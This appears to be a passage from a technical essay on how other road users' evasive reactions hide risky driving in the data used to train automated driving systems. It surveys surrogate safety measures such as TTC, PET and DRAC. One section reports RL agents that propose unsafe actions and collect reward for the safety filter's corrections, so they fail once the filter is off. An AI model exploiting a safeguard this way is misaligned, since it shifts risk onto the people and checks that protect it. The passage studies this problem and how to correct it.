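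In further studies, participants who knew about near misses chose riskier options than those who did not. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. Dillon and Tinsley define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure, so the managers in their studies benefited from luck, not from another person's reaction. Someone rating a driver might be stricter if the driver had frightened somebody. But if people who know about a near miss still tend to rate it as a success, training on their ratings would reproduce part of the error.

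A near miss can make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Field evidence is also mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some earlier findings that farmers became more cautious after a near miss and others that they came to expect less danger and more control. A developer could make use of the effect of interpretation by asking human judges how close an event came to a crash before asking them to score it.

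People can also grow bolder when nothing has gone wrong. In the main experiment of *The psychology of escalating risk*, 160 participants repeatedly walked on a virtual plank that appeared to hang in mid-air. Over time they took more risk and their emotional responses faded, and those whose anxiety or excitement faded fastest tended to increase their risk-taking most. If drivers behave similarly, they would rely on others more over time, and records from drivers who have got away with short gaps for years would contain more short gaps.

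### Agents trained behind a safety filter

Experiments with safety filters more closely resemble a learning system that others protect. A safety filter is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and, if the action would lead the agent to break a limit, replaces it with the nearest safe one. Here the agent is the initiator and the filter is the responder.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained agents to fly a simulated drone along a figure-eight path for five seconds. An agent could earn up to one point at each of 250 time steps, depending on how close the drone was to the path. The limits on the drone's position were 5 per cent tighter than the path, so an agent that followed the path perfectly would break them, and the safety filter had to hold it back.

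For the kind of algorithm they used, the training data pair the action the agent proposed with the result of the action the filter substituted. The agent can therefore propose something dangerous and receive the reward for something safe, much as A's driver gets the credit for a merge that B's driver rescued. To counter this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for each correction:

reward − α × (size of the correction)²

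They trained agents with four values of the weight α and tested them with the filter on and off. The average scores were:

| Penalty weight α | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Agents trained with penalty weights of 0.1 and 10 seem equally good with the filter on, but once it is off, the 0.1 agents can hardly follow the path. The task was possible without help, since agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 222.1 without the filter, but the 0.1 agents had learned to fly a drone that the filter kept under control.

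On average, a penalty of 10 removed the agents' dependence on the filter and kept their score within 2 per cent of the best. But without the filter, their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50, and all the agents broke limits, though heavier penalties led to fewer violations. The lightest penalty in this comparison was 0.1. In a separate comparison that included agents with no penalty, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that penalising corrections raised the score and reduced violations during training.

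Agents do not always learn to depend on a safety filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a simulated drifting car whose filter made fewer corrections as training went on. Early in training, the car strayed so far from its path that episodes ended prematurely despite the corrections. The agent therefore still faced some consequences of poor driving, which probably gave it an incentive to improve.

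### Objections

A system may still take risky actions when safe demonstrations far outnumber risky ones, depending partly on how it chooses its actions. If only 5 in 100 demonstrators accepted a gap, a system that always takes the most probable action will never merge into it, but one that picks actions at random according to their learned probabilities will do so one time in twenty. Risky actions can also be the majority in the situations where they occur, and then safe demonstrations from other situations do not help. At the end of a slip road in dense traffic, drivers may rarely get the 36 metres that regulators would require of an automated car, so most of the recorded merges there will be into shorter gaps, even if safe merges on emptier roads are more common overall.

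More data will contain crashes, but this helps less than it seems to. In a million merges with the figures above and q = 0.999, there would be about 20 crashes and 19,980 averted collisions. An imitator learns to merge even from the crashes, because the formula treats whatever the demonstrator did before the impact as correct. Developers can delete the 20 crash records, but the 19,980 averted collisions stay in the data.

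A reward maximiser learns from the crashes, and its estimate of the merge's value becomes more accurate, settling at 0.8. That value is correct for roads where other drivers avert 999 in 1,000 collisions, so more data from the same roads won't change it. Data from roads with less attentive drivers could, especially if the system could tell which kind of road it was on.

Relying on others can also be efficient. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and interferes no more than necessary, an agent can train without regard to safety and still arrive at the best policy that respects the limits. In the merge formula, such an ideal responder corresponds to q = 1, where the expected reward is b. The result is useful only if the filter stays on after training.

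Human drivers don't always compensate in time, and even when they do, they are worse off for it. B's driver has a fright and loses time, and the car behind B may have to brake as well. A's reward includes none of this. Some reliance on other drivers may still be worthwhile, as when a car slows to let a bus leave its stop, but a system can't find the right amount if its reward leaves out the effects on the drivers who respond.

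The strongest objection concerns imitation alone. An imitator that merges as often as people do, and in the same situations, should crash no more often than they do, provided that it perceives what the demonstrators perceived and other drivers react to it as they would to a person. In that case, the harm is that training preserves a human fault, which is less alarming than creating a new one.

Perception is the weaker of those two conditions. Grislain and colleagues point out that a human driver may react to a horn that a car without microphones can't detect. Similarly, A's driver might take a short gap after seeing B's driver wave, and a system whose cameras missed the wave would learn to take the gap without a wave.

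In a small maze experiment in the same paper, the demonstrator always knew where the goal was and walked straight to it, while the imitator could see only the squares around itself. The imitator needed to explore but had no demonstrations of exploring, and it did worse than an imitator whose demonstrator had the same limited view. Similarly, an imitator that copies a driver's confident merges without the information behind them will rely on other drivers more than that driver did, even if it merges no more often.

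### Penalising counterfactual harm

The drone experiment worked because the filter recorded each correction, so the researchers could penalize the agent for it. Traffic has no such record of the corrections other road users make. A developer would have to estimate what would have happened without those corrections and include that estimate in the reward.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a reward of this kind, mainly with medicine in mind. They say that an action harms someone if it leads to a strictly worse outcome than a reference action would have. They then subtract the probability of harm, multiplied by a weight β, from the outcome:

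outcome − β × (probability that the action does worse than the reference action)

In their opening example, doctors choose between surgery and medication for four patients at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases surgery is worse for the patient than medication would have been. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful cases to a quarter. A system that maximised the total would choose surgery both times.

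The method first estimates the probability of harm for each recorded decision and adjusts the recorded outcome with a penalty. A standard learning algorithm then trains on the adjusted data. Li and colleagues tried it on monthly records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four possible treatments. Without the penalty, the learned policy had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. Depending on the weights and assumptions, the penalty cut the harm rate by 51 to 76 per cent and the estimated outcome by 6 to 19 per cent.

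This penalty, as it stands, would barely discourage A from merging. Suppose the reference action is to wait on the slip road, which has a reward of zero. Merging is worse than waiting only if there is a crash, which has a probability of 0.00002 at q = 0.999. Even with β = 50, the penalty is 0.001. The comparison changes A's action but still lets B's driver prevent the crash, so an averted crash counts as no harm.

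The definition of compensation requires a different comparison, which keeps A's merge but removes B's reaction. The probability of harm is then the full chance of a collision course, 0.02. With the same weight, the penalty is 1, and the value of the merge falls from 0.8 to −0.2. The careful merge, which creates a collision course once in 50,000 attempts, still loses only 0.001, so a reward maximiser would now choose it.

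Li and colleagues' method relies on assumptions that would also cause trouble here, such as that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of action and its outcome. If drivers mostly take short gaps after the driver behind flashes the headlights, and the recordings don't show the flash, short gaps will look safer than they would be for a system that takes them without an invitation.

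Another assumption concerns how closely the outcomes of the two actions are related. Each patient receives only one treatment at a time, so no amount of data reveals how the same patient would have done on the other. If the outcomes follow normal distributions, the probability of harm is

Φ((r₀ − r) / σ), with σ² = s² + s₀² − 2ρss₀

where r and r₀ are the average outcomes of the action and the reference action, s and s₀ are their standard deviations, ρ is the correlation between them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. If ρ is 0, the action harms 24 per cent of people. If ρ is 0.9, it harms about 1 per cent. The same data fit both answers, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. In the HIV data the penalty reduced harm at all three values they tried.

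Someone also has to choose the reference action. For a merge, it could be waiting or slowing down to join behind B, and the estimated harm depends on which is chosen. Removing B's reaction instead avoids that choice, but it requires a model of how B would have moved without reacting and assumes that A would have carried on as recorded.

If a recording contains the positions and speeds of both cars, an analyst can calculate where B would have been without braking and how soon it would have reached A. This is an advantage over medicine, where doctors can't observe how a patient would have done on the other drug.

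## Measuring how close a collision came

The time B would have needed to reach A without braking is the time to collision (TTC). For two cars in the same lane, it is the gap between them divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap ÷ (rear car's speed − front car's speed)

For A's merge, TTC is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 seconds, and half that by the time B's driver starts to brake. The formula assumes that both cars hold their speed and direction, so an analyst needs only their positions and speeds to recalculate TTC at every instant of a recording. If the rear car is no faster than the front one, the cars would not collide under this assumption, and TTC is undefined.

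| Seconds after the merge | Gap | Closing speed | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 m | 8 m/s | 1.5 s |
| 0.75 (B starts to brake) | 6 m | 8 m/s | 0.75 s |
| 1.61 | 1.3 m | 2.8 m/s | 0.47 s |
| 2.0 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.4 s |
| 2.08 | 0.7 m | 0 | none |

TTC reaches its lowest point about 0.9 seconds into the braking and then rises, although the gap is still shrinking. Two seconds after the merge, it is almost back to its starting value, with B's bumper 70 centimetres from A's. When the cars are closest, they are moving at the same speed, so there is no TTC. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (Abdel-Aty, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists among the measure's weaknesses that it misses cars following each other very closely at similar speeds.

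### When to take the measurement

Analysts often describe an event by its lowest TTC. For A's merge that is 0.47 seconds, but the figure depends on how quickly B's driver reacts. If B's driver had braked just as hard but started after 0.25 seconds instead of 0.75, the lowest TTC would have been about 1.25 seconds. The event would look much milder, even though A's driver had done the same thing.

Two variants of TTC account for duration. Time-exposed TTC adds up how long TTC stays below a threshold, and time-integrated TTC also counts how far below it goes. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the merge has a time-exposed TTC of 2.0 seconds with the slower driver and 0.9 seconds with the quicker one. So time-exposed TTC also makes the merge look safer when B's driver compensates well.

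TTC at the merge is a better measure of A's decision, because it is 1.5 seconds whatever B's driver does next. Some researchers instead use time to accident, which is the TTC when evasive action begins. Here that would be 0.75 seconds for the slower driver and 1.25 seconds for the quicker one, so it still depends partly on B's driver. It also depends on how the analyst defines the start of an evasive action, as Abdel-Aty and colleagues point out.

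Time to collision (TTC) can't be measured at the merge if B is a cautious driver who eases off early. B has already slowed to A's speed when A moves over, so the gap isn't closing and TTC has no value. The analyst has to calculate it from B's speed before easing off.

### Adding acceleration and a second dimension

Modified TTC drops the assumption of constant speed and takes both cars' current acceleration into account. It is the first time t at which

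gap = closing speed × t + ½ × (rear car's acceleration − front car's acceleration) × t²

If B were accelerating at 2 m/s² at the merge, modified TTC would be 1.3 seconds instead of 1.5. If A were accelerating at 3 m/s² instead, which is enough to get clear of B, the equation would have no solution.

The equation also has no solution once B is braking at 6 m/s². This forecast is correct, since the braking is just enough to prevent a crash, but an analyst who looked only at that part of the recording would find no danger. Ordinary TTC ignores the braking and keeps falling, to 0.47 seconds. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at traffic lights, treats low TTC values during evasive action as possible false alarms. They would be false alarms for a system that warns drivers, but they are useful for finding compensation because each value shows what would happen if the responder stopped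 braking at that instant. The speed B has already lost still makes A look safer.

Both formulas also require the two cars to be travelling along the same line, so neither applies while A is still crossing the lane marking. Two-dimensional TTC predicts the patch of road each vehicle will occupy at each moment and finds the first moment the patches overlap. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general method. A model of vehicle movement predicts each path from the vehicle's current position, speed and steering. Another formula gives the shortest distance between the two vehicles' outlines, and TTC is the earliest future time when that distance is zero. Ordinary TTC is the special case in which both vehicles move along one line at constant speed.

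A computer usually has to search for that time step by step. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) represents vehicles as rectangles, moves them forward in small steps and checks whether a corner of one comes close to a corner of another. The check needs a small tolerance because two computed points almost never coincide exactly.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary TTC with their more detailed measure in two simulated cases. In the first, a car moving at 6 m/s accelerated towards a car doing 5 m/s. Ordinary TTC was initially 17.4 seconds, when the collision was 6.2 seconds away. In the second, a car steered into the path of one travelling alongside at the same speed, and ordinary TTC was initially 20.2 seconds instead of 4.7. The errors shrank as the vehicles converged, but when TTC reached 1.5 seconds it was still wrong by more than 0.25 seconds in the first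 case and more than 0.2 in the second. Li and colleagues put the error at about 20 per cent for values below 1.5 seconds. Salah and colleagues repeat that figure in their November 2026 review to show that one-dimensional values can mislead even in critical events.

The 20 per cent figure comes from only two cases, which the researchers designed to show the difference, and they treated the output of their own detailed vehicle model as the truth. The first case also has little to do with a second dimension, because the rear car drove in a straight line and the error came from its acceleration, which modified TTC would have taken into account. Still, a 20 per cent error would shift a TTC of 1.5 seconds by 0.3 seconds, enough to move many events across a threshold.

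### Post-encroachment time

When paths cross, engineers often use post-encroachment time (PET), the time between the first vehicle leaving the crossing point and the second reaching it. Suppose a car turns across oncoming traffic. Its rear bumper clears the crossing point at 10.0 seconds on the recording, and an oncoming car's front bumper reaches that point at 11.2 seconds, so the PET is 1.2 seconds. Engineers can calculate PET from these two observed times without a forecast.

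But the oncoming driver had braked. At its earlier speed, the car would have arrived 1.4 seconds sooner, at 9.8 seconds, and hit the turning car. If another driver turns in front of a car that arrives at 11.2 seconds without slowing, PET is also 1.2 seconds, even though nobody had to compensate.

Stronger compensation can remove an event from the data. If the oncoming driver had stopped and waited, PET could have been five seconds or more, too long for many analysts to count the event as a conflict. If the second road user never reaches the spot, there is no PET. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) also used TTC because it can have a value even when a pedestrian stops short of the vehicle's path.

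The same experiments calculated PET differently for pedestrians who crossed first. The researchers divided the vehicle's remaining distance by its speed, using the values at the moment the pedestrian left the vehicle's path. Braking after that moment no longer affects the result, although earlier braking still does.

Another variant removes more of the responder's help. Salah and colleagues describe "initially attempted" PET, from Gettman and Head's work, which replaces the oncoming car's actual arrival time with the one expected when the turning car began to cross. Suppose the turn began at 7.0 seconds, when the oncoming car was 2.8 seconds away at its current speed. Its expected arrival is 9.8 seconds, and the turning car left the spot at 10.0 seconds, so the initially attempted PET is 9.8 − 10.0 = −0.2 seconds. The negative value means that both cars would have been on the spot at once.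 For a turn into a genuine gap of 1.2 seconds, the two versions of PET would agree, so comparing them shows how much of the margin came from the responder. The comparison still misses any slowing by the responder before the turn began.

### Which measures are available during the event

A car can calculate TTC and its variants during the event, so it can use them to warn its driver or to brake. PET can be calculated only once the second road user reaches the conflict area, when a warning is useless. Some systems instead forecast when the first road user will leave that area and when the second will arrive. This gives a predicted PET earlier, but it depends on the forecast.

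| Measure | Assumption about motion | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | Both keep their speed and direction | During the event |
| Modified TTC | Both keep their acceleration | During the event |
| Two-dimensional TTC | Both follow a predicted path | During the event |
| Initially attempted PET | The second road user keeps its earlier speed | When the first road user clears the spot |
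| PET | None | When the second road user arrives |

A reviewer can calculate all of these measures from old driving logs. For that purpose, a measure's assumptions matter more than its timing, because they determine how much of the responder's reaction it leaves out. PET has the advantage of assuming nothing, but it therefore includes the whole reaction.

### Choosing a threshold

An analyst still has to decide how few seconds count as too close. Abdel-Aty and colleagues suggest a TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds at intersections, where studies have used values from 1 to 4 seconds, and 3 seconds on freeways, where studies have used 1.5 to 4. For PET at intersections, they suggest 1 to 3 seconds, with an upper limit of 5.

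To choose a threshold, an analyst can find the value at which the number of conflicts best matches the number of crashes, convert an accepted threshold from another measure, or watch traffic and find the value that separates conflicts from ordinary encounters. The resulting threshold depends on the setting, partly because drivers accept different gaps at different speeds. A single threshold can therefore overstate the danger in one kind of traffic and understate it in another.

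Kondyli, Schrock and Tousif (2023), in *Evaluation of Near-Miss Crashes Using a Video-Based Tool*, found PET thresholds from 1 to 6.5 seconds in earlier studies. One team compared ten thresholds with crash records from 18 intersections in Atlanta, and 1 second gave the closest match. Another team studied right-angle collisions at traffic lights and found a significant correlation with crashes using 6.5 seconds. PET in the crossing example is 1.2 seconds, so the event would count as a conflict under the 6.5-second threshold but not the 1-second one.

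A's merge is similarly sensitive. At the merge, TTC is well under the freeway threshold of 3 seconds. An analyst who used the lowest TTC and a threshold of 1 second would record a conflict if B's driver reacted slowly, but not if the driver reacted after 0.25 seconds.

The largest survey of this practice, *A Systematic Review of Traffic Conflict-Based Safety Measures* (2021), covers 386 studies of intersections from 2010 to 2019. TTC and PET were the most widely used measures across intersection types and study purposes. Using regression, the reviewers also found that thresholds were associated with the traffic environment, the data source and the purpose of the analysis. The last two have nothing to do with how dangerous an encounter is, so near-miss counts from different studies can't safely be compared.

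The review found few studies that validated the measures. It also found that researchers had concentrated on intersections with traffic lights and lacked suitable measures for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

### False alarms

A small time gap between a pedestrian and a car does not always mean danger. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb and steps into the road 0.8 seconds after a car has passed, PET is 0.8 seconds. PET is also 0.8 seconds if the pedestrian clears the car's path 0.8 seconds before it arrives, but in that case a stumble could be fatal. The formula in *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) subtracts the earlier time from the later one, so it gives both crossings the same value. An analyst can separate them by recording who went first. TTC would also help, since a car that has already passed is moving away.

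PET also raises false alarms in queues of traffic. Each car passes over the same stretch of road as the one in front, so cars following at an ordinary distance can have a PET of about a second. Abdel-Aty and colleagues recommend PET for crossing paths but not for rear-end conflicts. TTC is better suited to rear-end conflicts, though many studies question its use for crossing paths.

But TTC can make a routine stop look dangerous. Suppose a driver approaches a queue at a red light, brakes gently at 2 m/s² and stops 2 metres behind the last car. At 4 metres away, the driver is moving at 2.8 m/s, so TTC is 1.4 seconds, lower than the 1.5 seconds at A's merge. It is this low because TTC is calculated as if the driver will stop braking, which almost nobody does just before reaching a queue.

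Forecasting both road users' movements introduces further errors. *PRISA* (2026) describes a system that monitors intersections with roadside lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and predicts PET before the road users arrive. The software sometimes predicted that an approaching vehicle would go straight through the intersection, or that a turning one would cross the position of a stopped vehicle. These predictions produced very low PET values when there was little risk. The software also assigned a PET of zero whenever a road user was still in the conflict area at the end of the forecast.

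A threshold loose enough to catch every dangerous event can also flag nearly all the less dangerous ones. Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, tested this on 85 rear-end events from the 100-car study of everyday driving. Based on how the driver braked, they classed 28 events as high-risk and 57 as lower-risk. They then set the threshold for each of six measures so that it caught all 28 high-risk events. For TTC, this took a threshold of 4.5 seconds, which also flagged 50 of the 57 lower-risk events. The other five measures flagged between 50 and 55 of them.

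One event was responsible for much of this. In it, two cars were travelling fast at similar speeds, so TTC stayed high even though the situation was dangerous. A threshold that missed a few events would have raised fewer false alarms. The 100-car study had already identified the 57 lower-risk events as near misses, so the result shows that TTC is poor at ranking near misses by severity, at least when braking defines severity. It does not show how often a 4.5-second threshold would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic.

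Some newer systems use closeness as only one piece of evidence. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), which searches long traffic videos for conflicts, adjusts its distance threshold to the type of road user, closing speed, angle of approach, crowding and visibility. It calculates TTC only for pairs that are getting closer. To confirm a conflict, it also requires evidence from the road users' paths, location and reactions.

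### Sensor and tracking errors

All these calculations depend on accurate positions and speeds. Kondyli and colleagues checked a commercial tool from Transoft Solutions that calculates TTC and PET from traffic cameras. They used 120 hours of video from two intersections in Overland Park, Kansas, recorded in February and March 2021. They sampled about 10 per cent of the events that the tool had measured at under five seconds and timed each one by hand, frame by frame.

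The tool's values were usually too high, which made events look safer than they were. In the 51 most serious PET events from busy periods in sunny weather, it gave an average of 1.78 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds when measured by hand. The average percentage error ranged from 3.55 to 38.28 per cent, depending on the site, weather, traffic and measure. The highest figure came from only six events in the rain, but the tool was generally less accurate in wet weather, perhaps because of raindrops on the lens.

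The most dangerous events had the largest percentage errors. With the two sites combined, the average PET error was between 0.25 and 0.37 seconds in every category. That is about 7 or 8 per cent of a PET between 3 and 5 seconds, but 17 to 28 per cent of one below 2 seconds. The tool labels events with a PET below 2 seconds "critical", so it could easily put an event with a true PET of 1.8 seconds in a milder category.

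The main cause was the software's trouble locating vehicles' front and rear bumpers from different camera angles. Kondyli and colleagues expected an update to address this, so newer versions may do better. The check started from events the tool had found, so it couldn't reveal near misses the tool had overlooked.

In Kansas, the average error for critical events was at least as large for post-encroachment time (PET) as for time to collision (TTC), although Salah and colleagues say PET should be fairly insensitive to errors in recorded paths. PET depends directly on when the bumpers pass a point, so it becomes less accurate when software puts them in the wrong place.

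TTC also depends on where the gap between vehicles is measured. Some analysts measure from centre to centre instead of bumper to bumper, which Abdel-Aty and colleagues warn makes the gap too large. If A and B are each 4.5 metres long, the distance between their centres at the merge is 16.5 metres, and TTC is 2.1 seconds instead of 1.5.

Errors in speed affect TTC most when the cars are closing slowly. At the merge, an error of 1 m/s in the closing speed gives a TTC between 1.3 and 1.7 seconds. If B were closing at only 2 m/s, TTC would be 6 seconds, and the same error could give a value from 4 to 12 seconds.

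Lu and colleagues tested this sensitivity by adding 2,310 sets of random errors to the relative speeds in their recordings. TTC was the most affected of the six measures. Its score for separating high-risk from lower-risk events was 0.53 out of 1 without errors and changed by an average of only 0.02 with them. But the errors could have only a limited effect on the score because the 4.5-second threshold already flagged most of the events.

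Software can also lose track of a vehicle behind a lorry or confuse two vehicles that come close together. Salah and colleagues note that such mistakes tend to cluster where road users are negotiating who goes first, which is also where near misses happen. Smoothing the recorded paths helps with small jumps in position but can't fix every mix-up. If the software swapped the labels of A and B just after the merge, an analyst could still calculate the right TTC from the positions, but B's braking would appear in A's record.

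## Measuring who had to react, and how hard

Time to collision (TTC) does not depend on which driver caused the danger. Suppose A had been in the motorway lane for a minute, doing 22 m/s, and B came up from behind at 30 m/s. When B is 12 metres away, TTC is 1.5 seconds, just as it was at the merge. If B's driver again waits until the gap is 6 metres and then brakes at 6 m/s², every later TTC value also matches the merge. But here B's driver, not A's, created the danger and then removed it. To tell this approach from the merge, an analyst has to work out how much braking was needed, who did it, and whose movement made it necessary.

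### How hard B had to brake

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking a road user would need, starting now, to avoid a collision. Abdel-Aty and colleagues trace it to a 1976 proposal by Cooper and Ferguson. For one car following another, the calculation assumes that the front car keeps its speed. If the rear car is closing at speed v and brakes at a constant rate d, it matches the front car's speed after v ÷ d seconds, and the gap shrinks by v² ÷ 2d in the meantime. The cars just avoid touching if that distance equals the gap, so

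DRAC = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

At the merge, B needs to brake at 8² ÷ (2 × 12) = 2.7 m/s². By the time B's driver starts to brake, the gap is 6 metres and B needs to brake at 5.3 m/s². The driver brakes at 6 m/s², only slightly harder than necessary.

Analysts usually count a conflict when DRAC passes a threshold. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020), a simulation study of a system that warns drivers of hazards ahead, uses 3.35 m/s². DRAC is below that threshold when A starts to merge and passes it 0.3 seconds later, when the gap has shrunk to 9.6 metres. An analyst who measured DRAC only at the start of the merge, the moment that best reflects A's decision, would find no conflict.

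Using the peak DRAC can again hide a near miss when the rear driver reacts quickly. DRAC rises while the rear car brakes less than it needs to, and falls once it brakes more. B's value therefore peaks at 5.3 m/s² when the braking starts. If B's driver had reacted after 0.25 seconds instead of 0.75, the peak would have been 3.2 m/s² and the merge would not have counted as a conflict.

One remedy is to subtract the distance B covers, relative to A, during a standard reaction time. With a standard of 0.75 seconds, the merge scores 5.3 m/s² however quickly B's driver reacts. The score depends heavily on the standard, though. The 0.4 seconds that United Nations Regulation 157 allows gives 3.6 m/s², and a full second gives 8 m/s², close to the most a car can manage on a dry road.

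Thresholds also vary between studies. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses seven, from 2 to 5 m/s². A's manoeuvre exceeds only the lowest two at the moment of the merge, but exceeds all seven before B brakes. That paper and *Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment* (2022) also print the formula without the 2, which doubles every value, so A's merge would score 5.3 at the outset. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) includes the 2 and subtracts the front car's length to measure the gap from bumper to bumper. Anyone borrowing a threshold should check which formula it was used with.

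The danger of a given DRAC depends on how hard the car can brake. Abdel-Aty and colleagues describe the Crash Potential Index as the share of an encounter during which DRAC exceeds the car's maximum braking. That share is zero for B on a dry road. On a wet road where B could brake at no more than 5 m/s², the same reaction would have ended in a crash.

Deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) measures how hard B's driver had to brake, which time to collision (TTC) alone does not. But DRAC can be the same whether the car ahead has just moved into the lane or has been there for a minute and B comes up behind it, so it cannot be used to tell which driver created the conflict.

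### A limit on the braking a lane change can impose

Traffic simulations need a rule for when a simulated driver may change lanes, and a common one limits the effect on the car behind. In MOBIL, a model that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, a driver may move over only if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a set limit, for which they used 4 m/s². A lane change that meets this condition must also be worthwhile:

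own gain in acceleration + p × (followers' change in acceleration) > threshold

The followers are the car behind in the old lane and the car behind in the new one. The factor p measures the driver's politeness. A driver with p = 0 ignores any inconvenience to others that stays within the braking limit, and a driver with p = 1 counts it as heavily as their own gain.

MOBIL takes the follower's braking from whichever car-following model the simulation uses. If a programmer used plain DRAC, A's merge would be allowed, because 2.7 m/s² is below the limit of 4, and B would then need to brake at 5.3. Many car-following models also include a desired following distance, so they produce much harder braking at a gap of 12 metres, and the merge would not be allowed. Regulation 157 avoids the problem by allowing for reaction time, which raises B's required braking to 3.6 m/s², above the regulation's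 limit of 3.

### The moment evasive action begins

The Swedish traffic conflict technique, which researchers at Lund University developed in the 1970s, measures a conflict at the moment someone starts to react. Under the rules in Laureshyn and Várhelyi's manual, *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (2018), a conflict requires a collision course, meaning that the road users will collide unless one takes evasive action. The observer notes who acts first, whom the manual calls the "relevant road user", and estimates the TTC and that road user's speed at that moment, which are called the time to accident and the conflicting speed.

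In A's merge, the relevant road user is B, the time to accident is 0.75 seconds and the conflicting speed is 108 km/h. A chart converts the two numbers into a severity level, and conflicts above level 26 count as serious. The chart stops at 100 km/h, but 0.75 seconds at that speed is already far into the serious range.

The lines on the chart are based on a car's ability to stop on dry asphalt. B had to slow by only 8 m/s rather than stop, so the chart overstates how hard B's task was. Observers have mostly used the technique in towns, where paths often cross and a driver may have to stop. A later Swedish version grades conflicts by the ratio of TTC to closing speed. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong point out in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that this ratio is inversely proportional to the braking needed, so it ranks conflicts in the same order as DRAC.

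The relevant road user can be the initiator instead of the responder. That would have happened here if A's driver had noticed B and steered back before B braked. Observers sketch each conflict and write a short account of it, and these are a better guide to who caused it than the severity level.

The technique works less well for people on foot or on bicycles. More than 90 per cent of drivers' evasive manoeuvres are braking, but cyclists more often swerve, and pedestrians can stop or jump back almost instantly. Cyclists and pedestrians also often act first, and their low speed then lowers the severity level. The manual's example table lists 14 conflicts between cyclists and motor vehicles, with conflicting speeds of 8 to 32 km/h and none above level 26. One researcher suggested lowering the threshold for serious conflicts by one or two levels. Another suggested always using the motor vehicle's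 speed in conflicts with pedestrians.

The method is harder to automate than its simple definitions suggest. Laureshyn and Várhelyi report that the start of braking can be difficult to find in a car's speed record, even when observers agree about it on video. Accurate video measurements also show that in many conflicts observers rated as serious, the road users were not strictly on a collision course and would have narrowly missed each other.

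### Signs of a sharp reaction

An analyst can look for the driver's reaction itself instead of calculating how much braking was needed. Hard braking is the simplest sign. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, separates a sudden reaction from a planned one. If B's braking builds up to 6 m/s² in half a second, the jerk is 12 m/s³. A driver who takes two seconds to reach 2 m/s² on the way to a red light has a jerk of only 1 m/s³. For swerving, Abdel-Aty and colleagues list lateral deceleration and yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. Only these measures would detect a driver who steers around an obstacle without braking.

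These signs show that somebody reacted, but a driver can react sharply without need or too late. In Davis and colleagues' estimates for drivers stopping on a congested freeway, the three who crashed had braked considerably harder than those who stopped in time. Jerk is also sensitive to noise, because calculating it from recorded positions requires three successive rates of change.

The main drawback of these signs for judging A's merge is that they all appear in B's movements, so a recorder that measures only A's motion misses them.

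### Working out who did what

If the recording covers both cars, an analyst can assign the roles in four steps:

1. Find the start of the collision course, which is the first moment when the two would collide within a few seconds if both kept their present motion.
2. Compare each road user's speed and direction just before and just after that moment, to see whose change put them on course to collide.
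3. Find who changed speed or direction first after that, by how much, and whether the change was as large as DRAC required.
4. Apply the right-of-way rules to decide whether the initiator was also at fault.

In the merge, the collision course starts when A moves into B's lane. B's speed and direction are steady, so A is the initiator. B then brakes at 6 m/s², slightly more than the 5.3 m/s² required, while A continues as before, which makes B the responder. A's driver is also at fault under the United Nations convention.

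The second step gives no answer if neither road user changed anything. When B comes up behind a car that has been in the lane for a minute, both are moving steadily and are on a collision course as soon as B is within the time limit. The same is true of two cars approaching a crossroads at constant speed. An analyst then has to rely on the traffic rules, which make B responsible for keeping its distance and usually give one of the cars at the crossroads priority.

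Finding the start of a collision course is also difficult when drivers anticipate. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) studied 38 near-crashes in which a car cut in front of another. In 63 per cent of them, the driver behind began to slow while the other car was still entirely in its own lane. If an analyst counted the danger as starting when the car crossed the lane marking, most of these drivers would seem to have slowed for no reason. The first clear sideways movement is a better starting point, but cars also drift within their lanes. One of the driver models tested in the study does not respond to a car until it is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.

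### Four conventions for assigning roles

Researchers have several established ways of settling who did what, and they can disagree about the same event.

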